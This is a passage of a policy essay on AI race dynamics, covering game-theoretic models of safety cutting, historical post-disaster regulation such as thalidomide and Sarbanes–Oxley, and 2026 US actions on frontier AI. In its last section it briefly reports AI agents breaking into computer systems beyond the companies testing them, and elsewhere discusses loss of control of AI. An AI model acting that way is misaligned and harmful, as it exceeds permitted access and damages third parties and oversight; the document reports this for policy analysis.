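Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But as one of *n* equal teams it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, at:

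*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. These choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With two teams and both *e* and µ equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which teams know their own capability or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

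| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and when skill matters more relative to cutting corners (a higher µ). Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, having more teams makes the winner more likely to be a strong one that didn't need to take risks.

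To the researchers' surprise, teams in this model are safest when they don't know their own capabilities or their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind also cuts safety. This would be a reason for governments not to find out exactly how far ahead they are.

### When information helps

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If one state performs better than the other by an amount *d*, its chance of winning is:

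1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If *d* is 0.5, the better state wins 62 percent of the time when *m* is 1 and 95 percent when *m* is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's chance of winning. This is a problem for the lead-first argument, because people who say that a few months' delay could lose the race are describing a highly decisive race, the kind in which states have the most reason to skip precautions.

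Decisiveness also changes the effect of information. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, states that know each other's capabilities are safer than states that know only their own when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and less safe when it is above that.

The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that it was ahead, with 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The researchers chose the case to fit their model, but it fits only in part, because the United States kept building after 1961 and had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965.

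The incentive to skip precautions also depends on how close developers are to the finish. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers who must complete a number of steps to dominate a field. Those who take precautions spend more on each step and move more slowly. When few steps remain, the final prize makes up more of the reward, so developers gain more from speed. Unlike in Armstrong's model, the risk falls only on the developer who skipped the precautions, so the model fits a product failure better than a worldwide disaster.

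A leader who knows how capable a rival is may be tempted to cut corners, but knowing whether the rival has slowed down can help both sides. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at its own rate. A disaster becomes possible when the most advanced AI gets ahead of that research. Both companies race if the danger is low. If it is high, permanent racing is not an equilibrium, and for a range in between, both racing and going slowly are stable.

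Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new models for some time before releasing them, because a company that breaks an understanding with its rival can build a larger lead before the rival responds. Requiring companies to report models they use internally could therefore make restraint easier, as long as the reports reach the rival or someone it trusts.

Mistrust can keep competitors racing even when both would like to stop. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, if he would support a pause that every competitor joined, and he said "I think so." *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange, then models two companies that can each stop for good. If each thinks it too likely that the other will never stop, both keep going until disaster strikes, although each would have stopped if the other had.

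### A race between two states

A simpler example shows how much depends on what each side thinks of the other's victory. Two states each choose to be careful or fast. Winning is worth 100 to a state, a rival's win is worth 20, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. A disaster follows 5 percent of the time if the winner was careful and 30 percent if it was fast. If both states make the same choice, each wins half the time, and if they differ, the fast one wins 90 percent of the time.

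If both are careful, each has an equal chance of 100 and 20, which averages 60, and avoids disaster 95 percent of the time. That is worth 57. A fast state facing a careful one gets:

(0.9 × 0.7 × 100) + (0.1 × 0.95 × 20) = 64.9

The table gives all four results, and then the same results if a rival's win is worth 80 instead of 20.

| A state's choice and its rival's | Rival's win worth 20 | Rival's win worth 80 |
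|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 57 | 85.5 |
| Fast against careful | 64.9 | 70.6 |
| Careful against fast | 22.1 | 59.9 |
| Both fast | 42 | 63 |

When a rival's win is worth 20, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 42 each, instead of the 57 they would get if neither raced, and the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 30 percent.

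When a rival's win is worth 80 to a state, that state does best by being careful if its rival is careful. Mutual care is now stable, but so is mutual racing, because a state facing a fast rival gets 63 by racing and only 59.9 by being careful. With these numbers, racing is the only stable result if a rival's win is worth less than about 41. If it is worth more than about 91, being careful is better whatever the rival does.

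Between those values, each state's choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to be careful. If a rival's win is worth 80, a state should be careful as long as it sees at least a 17 percent chance that its rival will be, and that threshold rises to about 77 percent if a rival's win is worth 50.

An official who calls China a "supervillain", or who says that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled ahead, is putting a low value on a Chinese victory. That value may be correct. If it is too low, describing AI development as a race could help create one, because a situation in which both countries could safely be careful can become one in which neither will be, even with no change in the technology.

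Fear of disaster has the opposite effect, but it takes much more fear to stop a race than to keep one from starting. Suppose again that a rival's win is worth 20, but that a disaster is worth a negative amount instead of 0. Mutual care becomes stable once a disaster is worth less than about −35. Mutual racing remains stable until a disaster is worth about −800, because a state that slows down alone only reduces the chance of disaster from 30 to 27.5 percent.

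Using a more detailed model, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) found in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that pausing work on superintelligence serves a state's own interest if it is worried enough about losing control. They think this worry is growing, and cite opinion polls and open letters by researchers. Those sources show the views of voters and scientists, but the model depends on the views of governments. President Trump was dismissing fears of extinction as recently as September 2026.

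### What goes into the numbers

Most of these results assume that precautions slow development, and nobody has measured how much a month's delay at an AI company improves safety. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent chance of catastrophe for a racing state on surveys of researchers. The 5 and 30 percent in the two-state example are invented. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious than the models, saying that countries "may face" a trade-off between capability and safety, particularly if they think that others are not taking comparable measures.

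Many of the models also end when somebody wins, whereas competition in AI may have no end point, and they usually treat a country as a single decision-maker. They are useful for checking whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but they cannot give the probability of an AI disaster or establish whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, a contest of trust or neither.

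There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and more immediate money, but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the version of the game. The results suggest that people took risks partly because of early habits, their opponent's choices and fear of falling behind, not just because they liked risk. However, each player's risk affected only that player, so the experiment is weaker evidence about dangers that everyone would share, and governments may not behave as volunteers do.

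### Whether a lead buys time

People who want to secure the lead first can accept that close races are dangerous, since a large lead would make the race less close. Armstrong's model partly supports them. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the next team divided by the enmity between the teams. A team with a lead of 0.4 chooses a safety level of only 0.4 if enmity is 1, but takes every precaution if enmity is 0.4 or lower. A country can therefore become safer by widening its lead or by improving relations with its rival. A policy that widens the lead but worsens relations, as a chip ban might, could fail to make the race any safer.

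The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculated how long a leader could stop before its rival caught up. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer, so it slows down. Let *u* be the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research. If both work at steady speeds before the halt, the follower catches up after:

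lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

A follower that is six months behind and gets half its progress from the leader (*u* = 1) needs about 8.3 months to catch up. If it gets four-fifths of its progress from the leader (*u* = 4), it needs about 12. A six-month lead may therefore give the leader more than six months for safety work. But Gan didn't measure how much any country learns from its rival. He took the 12-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calculated that the follower would have to get about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader to take that long.

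Computing power strongly affects how quickly a follower can catch up. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. This supports denying China advanced chips, at least if the American lead is meant to buy time.

The same model contains the strongest evidence for the fifth premise. In its scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. It falls to 29 percent if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27 percent if both countries pause together. The scenario assumes that full-speed development is extremely dangerous, so the differences between these figures are more informative than their absolute values.

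That comparison also assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both countries' AI, perhaps by intervening against the other's programme. For a joint pause of 24 months, Gan puts the chance of catastrophe at 7 percent under this assumption, and at 79 percent if the follower continues its own less careful programme after the leader has finished. Even a leader that handled its own AI perfectly would have to keep its rival from causing a disaster, and nobody who makes the lead-first argument has explained how it would do so.

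Gan also found that some safety rules can backfire. A monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader's own programme safer, but it raises the global risk if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when AI is very capable and the follower can catch up. This is a fair warning about unilateral rules, but the problem is the timing of the delay, so it doesn't count against every rule that slows the leader.

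A large lead can also make the follower reckless. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if two states are only moderately hostile, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' account of that paper, a wider gap makes disaster more likely if the states are very hostile. Roussel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake. A lead therefore seems to improve safety most when the states could live with each other's success, and least when one considers the other's victory catastrophic, as some people consider a Chinese victory.

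A leader that has time to slow down may still race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a company is slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down. For each unit of its initial profit, the leading company earns 0.3396 if it goes slowly until the rival catches up, and 0.3448 if it races immediately. The difference is only 1.5 percent, but a company that maximises profit would race.

The United States also has several leading companies, and a national lead of six months over China doesn't give any of them six months over the others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) modelled three companies competing through the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when the companies race and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan again took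 from the AI Futures Project. If all three adopt a common limit on the computing power they devote to research, set to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 4.1 percent. If only one company adopts the limit, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Dario Amodei's position shows how these pressures combine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. Yet in an interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". *Who Can Say No?* (2026) adds that investors have already bet on fast progress. It cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

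American companies may be unable to use the national lead for safety unless something binds them all. They could make a binding agreement among themselves, but the obvious alternative is a law. The fifth premise may therefore depend on the rules that supporters of the lead-first argument want to postpone.

### Sabotage and the Manhattan Trap

A country's bid for a permanent lead in AI could be dangerous before anyone had built the AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a superpower would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its survival, because the rival could either lose control of the AI and endanger everyone or keep control and dominate everyone else. The threatened state would therefore sabotage the project preemptively. The paper calls this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It predicts that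 an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had recommended in 2024, would typically lead to "extreme escalation".

In the two-state example, if a rival's win is worth 20, racing against a careful rival is worth 64.9 and being careful is worth 57. If racing also had more than about a 12 percent chance of provoking a war as bad as an AI disaster, being careful would be better.

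Some opponents of racing would not rely on the threat of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that sabotage could escalate and would only slow AI down, and that new technology could make the deterrence temporary. A state would also have to notice a rival's dangerous progress in time to sabotage it. It can find a large data centre in satellite images, as Epoch AI did with Huawei's site at Horinger, but the images will not show whether a model inside has begun to speed up AI research.

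A rival would also have to believe in the danger before it resorted to sabotage, and China's leaders show little sign of that belief in their published plans. An American official who thinks China is racing because the winner will dominate should take the threat of sabotage more seriously than one who thinks China mainly wants better factories.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing are reasons not to race. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and put their survival first. If both are true, the paper argues, a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of AI and of undermining liberal democracy. The risk to democracy is a particular problem for Americans who want their country to lead because it is a democracy.

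They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, and so think cooperation is achievable. The example in which a rival's win is worth 80 is similar, because each state would be careful if it expected the other to be.

One objection is that mutual racing is stable in a trust dilemma too. To stop racing, each government would have to convince the other that it had slowed down, and Amodei said at Davos that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Katzke and Futerman have a good argument that both countries would gain from cooperating, but it does not show that either will trust the other enough to start.

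People who think that fast development is safe can also reject the argument. If a fast winner in the two-state example caused a disaster only 5 percent of the time, as a careful winner does, two racing states would each get 57, the same as two careful states. Trump's belief that the dangers "won't happen" is therefore consistent with racing. An official such as Mike Johnson, who accepts that AI could "run away", has to explain why the prize is worth a greater chance of that.

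A supporter of racing could instead drop the assumption that superintelligence would be decisive. China would then have less reason to attack an American project, but the United States would also have much less reason to postpone safety rules, because a lag of a few months would no longer be permanent.

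## How good rules made after disasters have been

A country that postpones safety rules may write them only after something has gone wrong. John Cochrane expects such rules to be better, because legislators will know what the danger is, while Frazier and Rozenshtein expect them to be worse, because people will write them in a panic. American history partly supports both views.

### Why disasters produce laws

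The political scientist John Kingdon explained in a 1984 book why governments suddenly act on problems they have long ignored. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise his theory, policymaking has three streams: the problems that worry people, the policies specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes the public mood. The streams mostly run separately, but when they meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people who have promoted a proposal for years can attach it to the problem in the news.

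A disaster can create an opportunity to change policy. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most of them changed which issues dominated debate in their field. He calls them focusing events, meaning rare, harmful events that affect a particular community and that leaders and the public learn of at the same time.

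Birkland once thought that disasters made the cause of a problem clearer and so helped governments choose a remedy. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he is less sure. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried weapons through lax airport checks and got past cockpit doors that did not lock. Congress dealt with both weaknesses, but its first major response was the Patriot Act, much of which conservatives had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not start work until more than a year later.

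Some crises produce no law. The stock market crash of October 1987 was the largest one-day fall up to then. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, used it to ask Congress for power over financial derivatives, but Congress refused. People who wait for a disaster to build support for a law may therefore still not get the votes.

### Thalidomide

In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, the US Congress passed a law that let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuse to approve a drug without adequate evidence of safety. The law later spared the United States most of the harm from thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957 that caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, used her authority under the law to refuse to approve thalidomide without better evidence of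 safety.

However, the 1938 law still let manufacturers distribute unapproved drugs for clinical trials. While thalidomide's manufacturer waited for approval, it gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them to about 20,000 trial patients, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 of these women later reported babies with deformities.

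Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill had grown out of hearings on high prices. Congress had seemed ready to block reform, according to EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment*. In July 1962 Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide to revive his bill. Both houses passed a new version unanimously on 2 October, and President Kennedy signed it eight days later.

The law only partly matched the disaster. Its best-known provision made manufacturers prove that a drug worked before selling it, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. The law also tightened control of clinical trials and required manufacturers to report serious side effects. These provisions, some of which the FDA drafted with thalidomide in mind, addressed the cause much more directly. The law left out most of Kefauver's proposals for lowering prices.

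A rule can be useful even if it doesn't address the disaster that prompted it. When the FDA reviewed older medicines under the new standard, it found more than 1,000 products ineffective. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in the 1970s that the same standard had greatly reduced the number of new drugs, so its overall value is still debatable. Congress didn't seriously address slow reviews until it introduced user fees in 1992, thirty years after the law.

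### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor's fuel melted. Birkland notes that by all accounts the accident killed nobody.

After the Three Mile Island accident, President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which took seven months to report. It blamed training, procedures and management more than equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then required better operator training, clearer control rooms and stronger emergency plans, and the industry set up an institute to inspect plants and share lessons between them. Nobody had drafted a complete set of rules in advance, yet these measures addressed the causes of the accident better than the drug law passed after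 thalidomide addressed the causes of that disaster.

This is probably because the investigation came before most of the rules, and because the regulator already had engineers and legal powers, so it didn't have to wait for Congress. The second reason supports preparing to regulate AI early, as Winter and Bullock advise.

In September 1977, eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there made a similar mistake, but the reactor was running at low power and they recovered in time. An engineer at the company that had built both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident. The Davis-Besse incident injured nobody, so a reporting rule as narrow as California's would have missed it. But people in the nuclear industry knew about it, so collecting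 reports is not enough unless somebody acts on them.

Cochrane blames vague fears for the loss of a generation of nuclear power. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who concluded that by 1974 there was almost no prospect of new civilian reactors. If they are right, the rules made after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident did not start the decline, though earlier fear of nuclear power may have.

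### Enron and the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating profits. The House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate did not act until July, after an even larger accounting fraud had come to light at the telecoms company WorldCom. President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on 30 July, eight months after Enron's collapse. The act created a public board to oversee auditors, made executives certify their accounts, and required an outside auditor to check a company's internal controls against fraud and error.

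The Act's most prominent critic is the Yale law professor Roberta Romano. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, argues that Congress took old proposals off the shelf, presented them as answers to Enron and ignored research showing that they wouldn't work. She examines four of the Act's provisions in detail, and has the most evidence on two of them:

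- **Independent audit committees:** the Act says that only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees a company's audit. Of 16 studies, ten found no benefit from complete independence and one had inconsistent results. Romano considers three of the remaining five unreliable.
- **Consulting by auditors:** the Act bans auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Of 25 studies, 19 gave no support to the idea that such sales made the audits of large companies worse, and three of those found that they made audits better.

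The provision on loans to executives is the clearest example of the harm haste can do. Bills in both chambers would have made companies disclose these loans. Two senators then offered a floor amendment to ban the loans, and the Senate adopted it without debate. Romano thinks disclosure would have ended the bad loans and kept those that helped managers buy shares in their own companies.

Romano also argues that small companies paid the most relative to their revenue. In a survey, companies with revenue above $5 billion expected to spend $2.9 million each on outside help with the rules on internal controls, or about 0.06 percent of $5 billion. Those with revenue below $25 million expected to spend $222,200 each, or about 0.9 percent of $25 million. She acknowledges that only ten small companies answered.

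Her evidence is good against the claim that the two rules improve accounts in general, but weaker against the claim that they help prevent a rare, enormous fraud. An expert panel reviewed 37 audits in which the auditor also sold the client other services, and found none that were worse as a result. But even if such sales had ruined 2 percent of all audits, the panel would have had a 47 percent chance of finding no bad ones (0.98<sup>37</sup>). People who worry about AI catastrophes have the same difficulty in showing that a rule works, since a rule against a rare disaster will seldom show a benefit in ordinary years.

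Romano also leaves the new audit board out of her critique, although it was probably the provision that best fitted the scandal. Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, told Congress that restatements and fraud had been rising for a decade while "largely toothless" self-regulatory bodies oversaw auditors. Coates is a Harvard law professor who has advised the board, so he is not a neutral witness, but the connection with Enron is plain because Enron's auditor had approved its accounts.

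### Ratchet or sine curve

Romano later generalised her argument into an "Iron Law" of American financial regulation. According to *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, legislators who feel they must act quickly adopt ready-made solutions and leave much of the rest to agencies. Each crisis adds more rules, few are removed, and regulation becomes less effective as they accumulate. She would like emergency laws to expire unless Congress reviews and renews them.

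In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, John Coffee (2012) of Columbia University argues that the financial industry normally gets its way because it is rich and well organised, while investors are numerous and scattered. He argues that only a major crisis makes it worthwhile for a politician to organise the investors. Once the crisis has passed, enforcement weakens and the industry wins back much of what it lost, a cycle he calls the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, lawmakers who refuse to pass reforms after a crisis will usually not get another chance until the next one.

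The two accounts make different predictions, and the later history of Sarbanes–Oxley partly supports both. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and found the Act almost intact, as Romano would expect. But regulators and Congress had repeatedly loosened its most criticised part, the outside check on internal controls. The audit board simplified the check in 2007, and most companies that answered an SEC survey said this had cut their costs by a quarter or more. Congress permanently exempted small companies in 2010, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years.

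Those changes fit Coffee's claim that flaws in a crisis law soon get fixed. They were easier to make because Congress had let the board write the detailed standards. The limits on consulting by auditors, which Congress wrote into the statute, have hardly changed. A legislature that must act quickly would therefore do better to set a rule's aim and leave the details to an agency, if it trusts the agency.

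"Quack" is too strong a word for the Act, but nobody has yet shown that it did more good than harm. Coates and Srinivasan found that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that research could not show how much of this was due to the Act, and they called the evidence on its overall value inconclusive. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the Act was uneven and rushed but thought that it had improved how companies were run.

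### Restraint before any disaster

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, but some biologists worried that the experiments could create dangerous microbes. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

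The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research, turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and banned a few experiments. NIH began to relax them in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the dangers were smaller than people had feared.

No accident followed the Asilomar guidelines, but the danger now looks small, so they may not have prevented one. Asilomar is therefore limited evidence that early rules prevent disasters, but it shows that people can write workable rules before they understand a risk and then loosen them as they learn, despite Collingridge's dilemma.

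The biologists had an easier task than AI regulators have. Their community was fairly small, many of them depended on NIH grants, and almost no industry yet existed that would lose money from a pause. NIH could not bind private companies, which followed the guidelines voluntarily. AI companies pay for their own research and compete for enormous sums, so the threat of losing a grant would not restrain them.

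| | Thalidomide | Three Mile Island | Enron | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Was a draft ready?** | Yes, but mainly about drug prices | No | Yes, for several provisions | No |
| **How long did action take?** | About 3 months from the American press reports | 7 months to the commission's report, longer for the rules | 8 months from the bankruptcy | 16 months from Asilomar to the guidelines |
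| **Did the rule fit the cause?** | Partly | Mostly | Well on oversight of auditors, doubtfully elsewhere | There was no harm to fit |
| **Did anyone revise it?** | Yes, though slow reviews lasted for decades | Yes, and the regulator later had to justify the cost of most new demands on existing plants | Yes, mainly the check on internal controls | Yes, within about two years |

These four cases are all American and too few to generalize from, but they are evidence against the idea that waiting for harm reliably produces well-targeted rules. The two laws passed most quickly were based on drafts written for other purposes, and the best-targeted measures came from an existing regulator that had an investigation to work from.

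### What waiting does to the rules

A crisis can create the political will to pass a law, but someone needs to have drafted it already, and rushing can spoil even a finished plan. The British government had planned changes to its insolvency law before the Covid-19 pandemic, and an Act based on them passed in 2020. *Mid-Crisis Restructuring Law Reform in the United Kingdom* concludes that the Act departed from the plan in "material and undesirable ways", and that haste left no time to work out how the new rules would fit with the old ones. People who want to delay AI rules until there is proof of harm should therefore still want them drafted and tested now.

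A crisis can also produce rules harsher than those legislators or regulators had recently rejected. In 2000 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, tried to stop auditors from designing financial information systems for their clients and from doing their internal audits. Opposition forced him to leave both bans out of the final rule, but Congress enacted them two years later.

The risk of a strict rule after a crisis gives opponents of AI regulation their own reason to support a milder rule early. Suppose a developer cares only about avoiding delay, and faces a 20 percent chance of a crisis leading to a rule that delays its next model by 100 days. Its expected delay is 20 days. If a milder rule now would delay the model by 10 days but cut the chance of a crisis to 5 percent, the expected delay would fall to 15 days (10 + 0.05 × 100), so the developer should support the milder rule. People who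 worry that the United States will lose its lead in AI could make the same calculation for the country.

The calculation assumes that the early rule makes a crisis less likely, or at least makes the response milder. If it does neither, the developer is delayed by both rules, and its expected delay rises to 30 days. Something like this happened to the accountants, who accepted a compromise in 2000 but were not protected by it when Enron collapsed anyway. The biologists did better, as Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the late 1970s and passed none, probably in part because the NIH guidelines already existed.

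Disclosure rules may be the best protection against an overreaction. Coates told Congress that laws made after scandals can be prescriptive, especially when the behaviour behind them "took place in the dark". If officials already know how a company tests its models, they can aim a new rule at the test that failed. Otherwise, a broad ban may look like the only safe choice.

### Where AI may be different

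AI changes faster than drugs, reactors or accounting did. The Kemeny Commission needed seven months to explain one accident, and reactors of the same design were still running when it finished. By CAISI's estimate, a Chinese model caught up with GPT-5 in about the time Congress took to pass Sarbanes–Oxley. A rule written around the faults of one model could be out of date by the time it takes effect. This is a reason to give a standing agency the power to update the details of the rules, as Congress did with auditing.

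Governments may also be unable to withdraw a dangerous model. Health officials could take thalidomide off the market, and operators could shut down a damaged reactor. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off even faster. But once a model's weights are public or stolen, people can keep copies anywhere, and a law passed after a disaster will affect only later models. Open models trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks by only a few months, which leaves little time to legislate before they catch up.

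Finally, people may not be able to tell that AI caused a harm. Thalidomide caused rare and distinctive deformities, yet it stayed on sale in West Germany for about four years. Malicious code does not necessarily show which model wrote it, and an increase in fraud could have many causes. Harms that build up slowly or have no clear source would not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event, so they might never open a policy window. A government that promises to regulate once it has proof could then wait indefinitely while the damage continues. Developers' records would sometimes help, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but developers will have no records of a model that an attacker runs on his own machine.

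## What Washington did when AI warnings arrived in 2026

The Trump administration planned to protect the American lead in AI first and deal with the technology's dangers as they appeared. Some appeared in 2026, when Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and, a few months later, AI agents broke into computer systems outside the companies that were testing them. These events show whether officials heard about dangers in time and had a good way of acting on them, but not how the plan would work in a catastrophe, because neither event was one.

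### Mythos and the cancelled signing

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. It could help a hospital patch its systems or help a criminal break into them. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, traces the administration's later actions on frontier models to this announcement. Until then the administration had mostly removed AI rules. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* contrasts the reviews that followed with the earlier preference for light regulation, which was meant to help American companies compete with Chinese ones.

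No federal rule required Anthropic to warn anyone. Biden's 2023 order would have made it report its test results, but Trump had revoked that order. Anthropic disclosed the danger anyway, so the lack of a rule did little harm in this case.

For some weeks people in Washington discussed an "FDA for AI", an agency whose approval models would need before release, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The draft order that reached Trump in May was much milder, letting developers volunteer a model for testing 90 days before release. On 21 May he cancelled the signing because he thought it could get in the way of America's lead in AI.

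This is the clearest known case of the competitive argument changing a decision about AI safety, because the president gave that argument at the time as his reason for not signing a particular document. However, the scheme would have been voluntary, so it could have delayed only companies that chose to join or felt they had to.

### What Trump signed

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Most of it is about defending computer networks. Agencies had 30 days to strengthen government systems and to help operators such as rural hospitals and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to patch first.

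These measures were a sensible response to Mythos, because defenders have to patch faster if attackers can find flaws faster. They also do nothing to slow AI developers. Their weakness is funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse for the coming financial year.

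The part on frontier models sets out a procedure:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
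4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that the order asked for a month of early access instead of 90 days. This was the main change from the draft, which was already voluntary, as IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* makes clear. The longest delay a review could cause fell from between a third and a half of the lead, as David Sacks estimated it, to between a ninth and a sixth.

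The public could wait longer than a month, however. The 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have it before its public release.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It sets no penalty for developers that decline to take part and gives the government no power to block a release. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to join, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

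The NYU centre is more favourable, arguing that a workable compulsory system would need a government test for dangerous ability, and that the order is therefore a sturdier foundation than Biden's. Its argument has some merit on measurement, since Biden's order relied on computing power. But the new test covers only cyberattacks, so it would miss a model that could help people make biological weapons but was poor at hacking. Biden's order covered biological weapons as well.

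The White House presented all this as part of the contest for leadership. Trump's introduction credits the American lead partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The White House summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls Biden's AI policies "overreaching and harmful". Three days after signing, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff.

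### Ten days later

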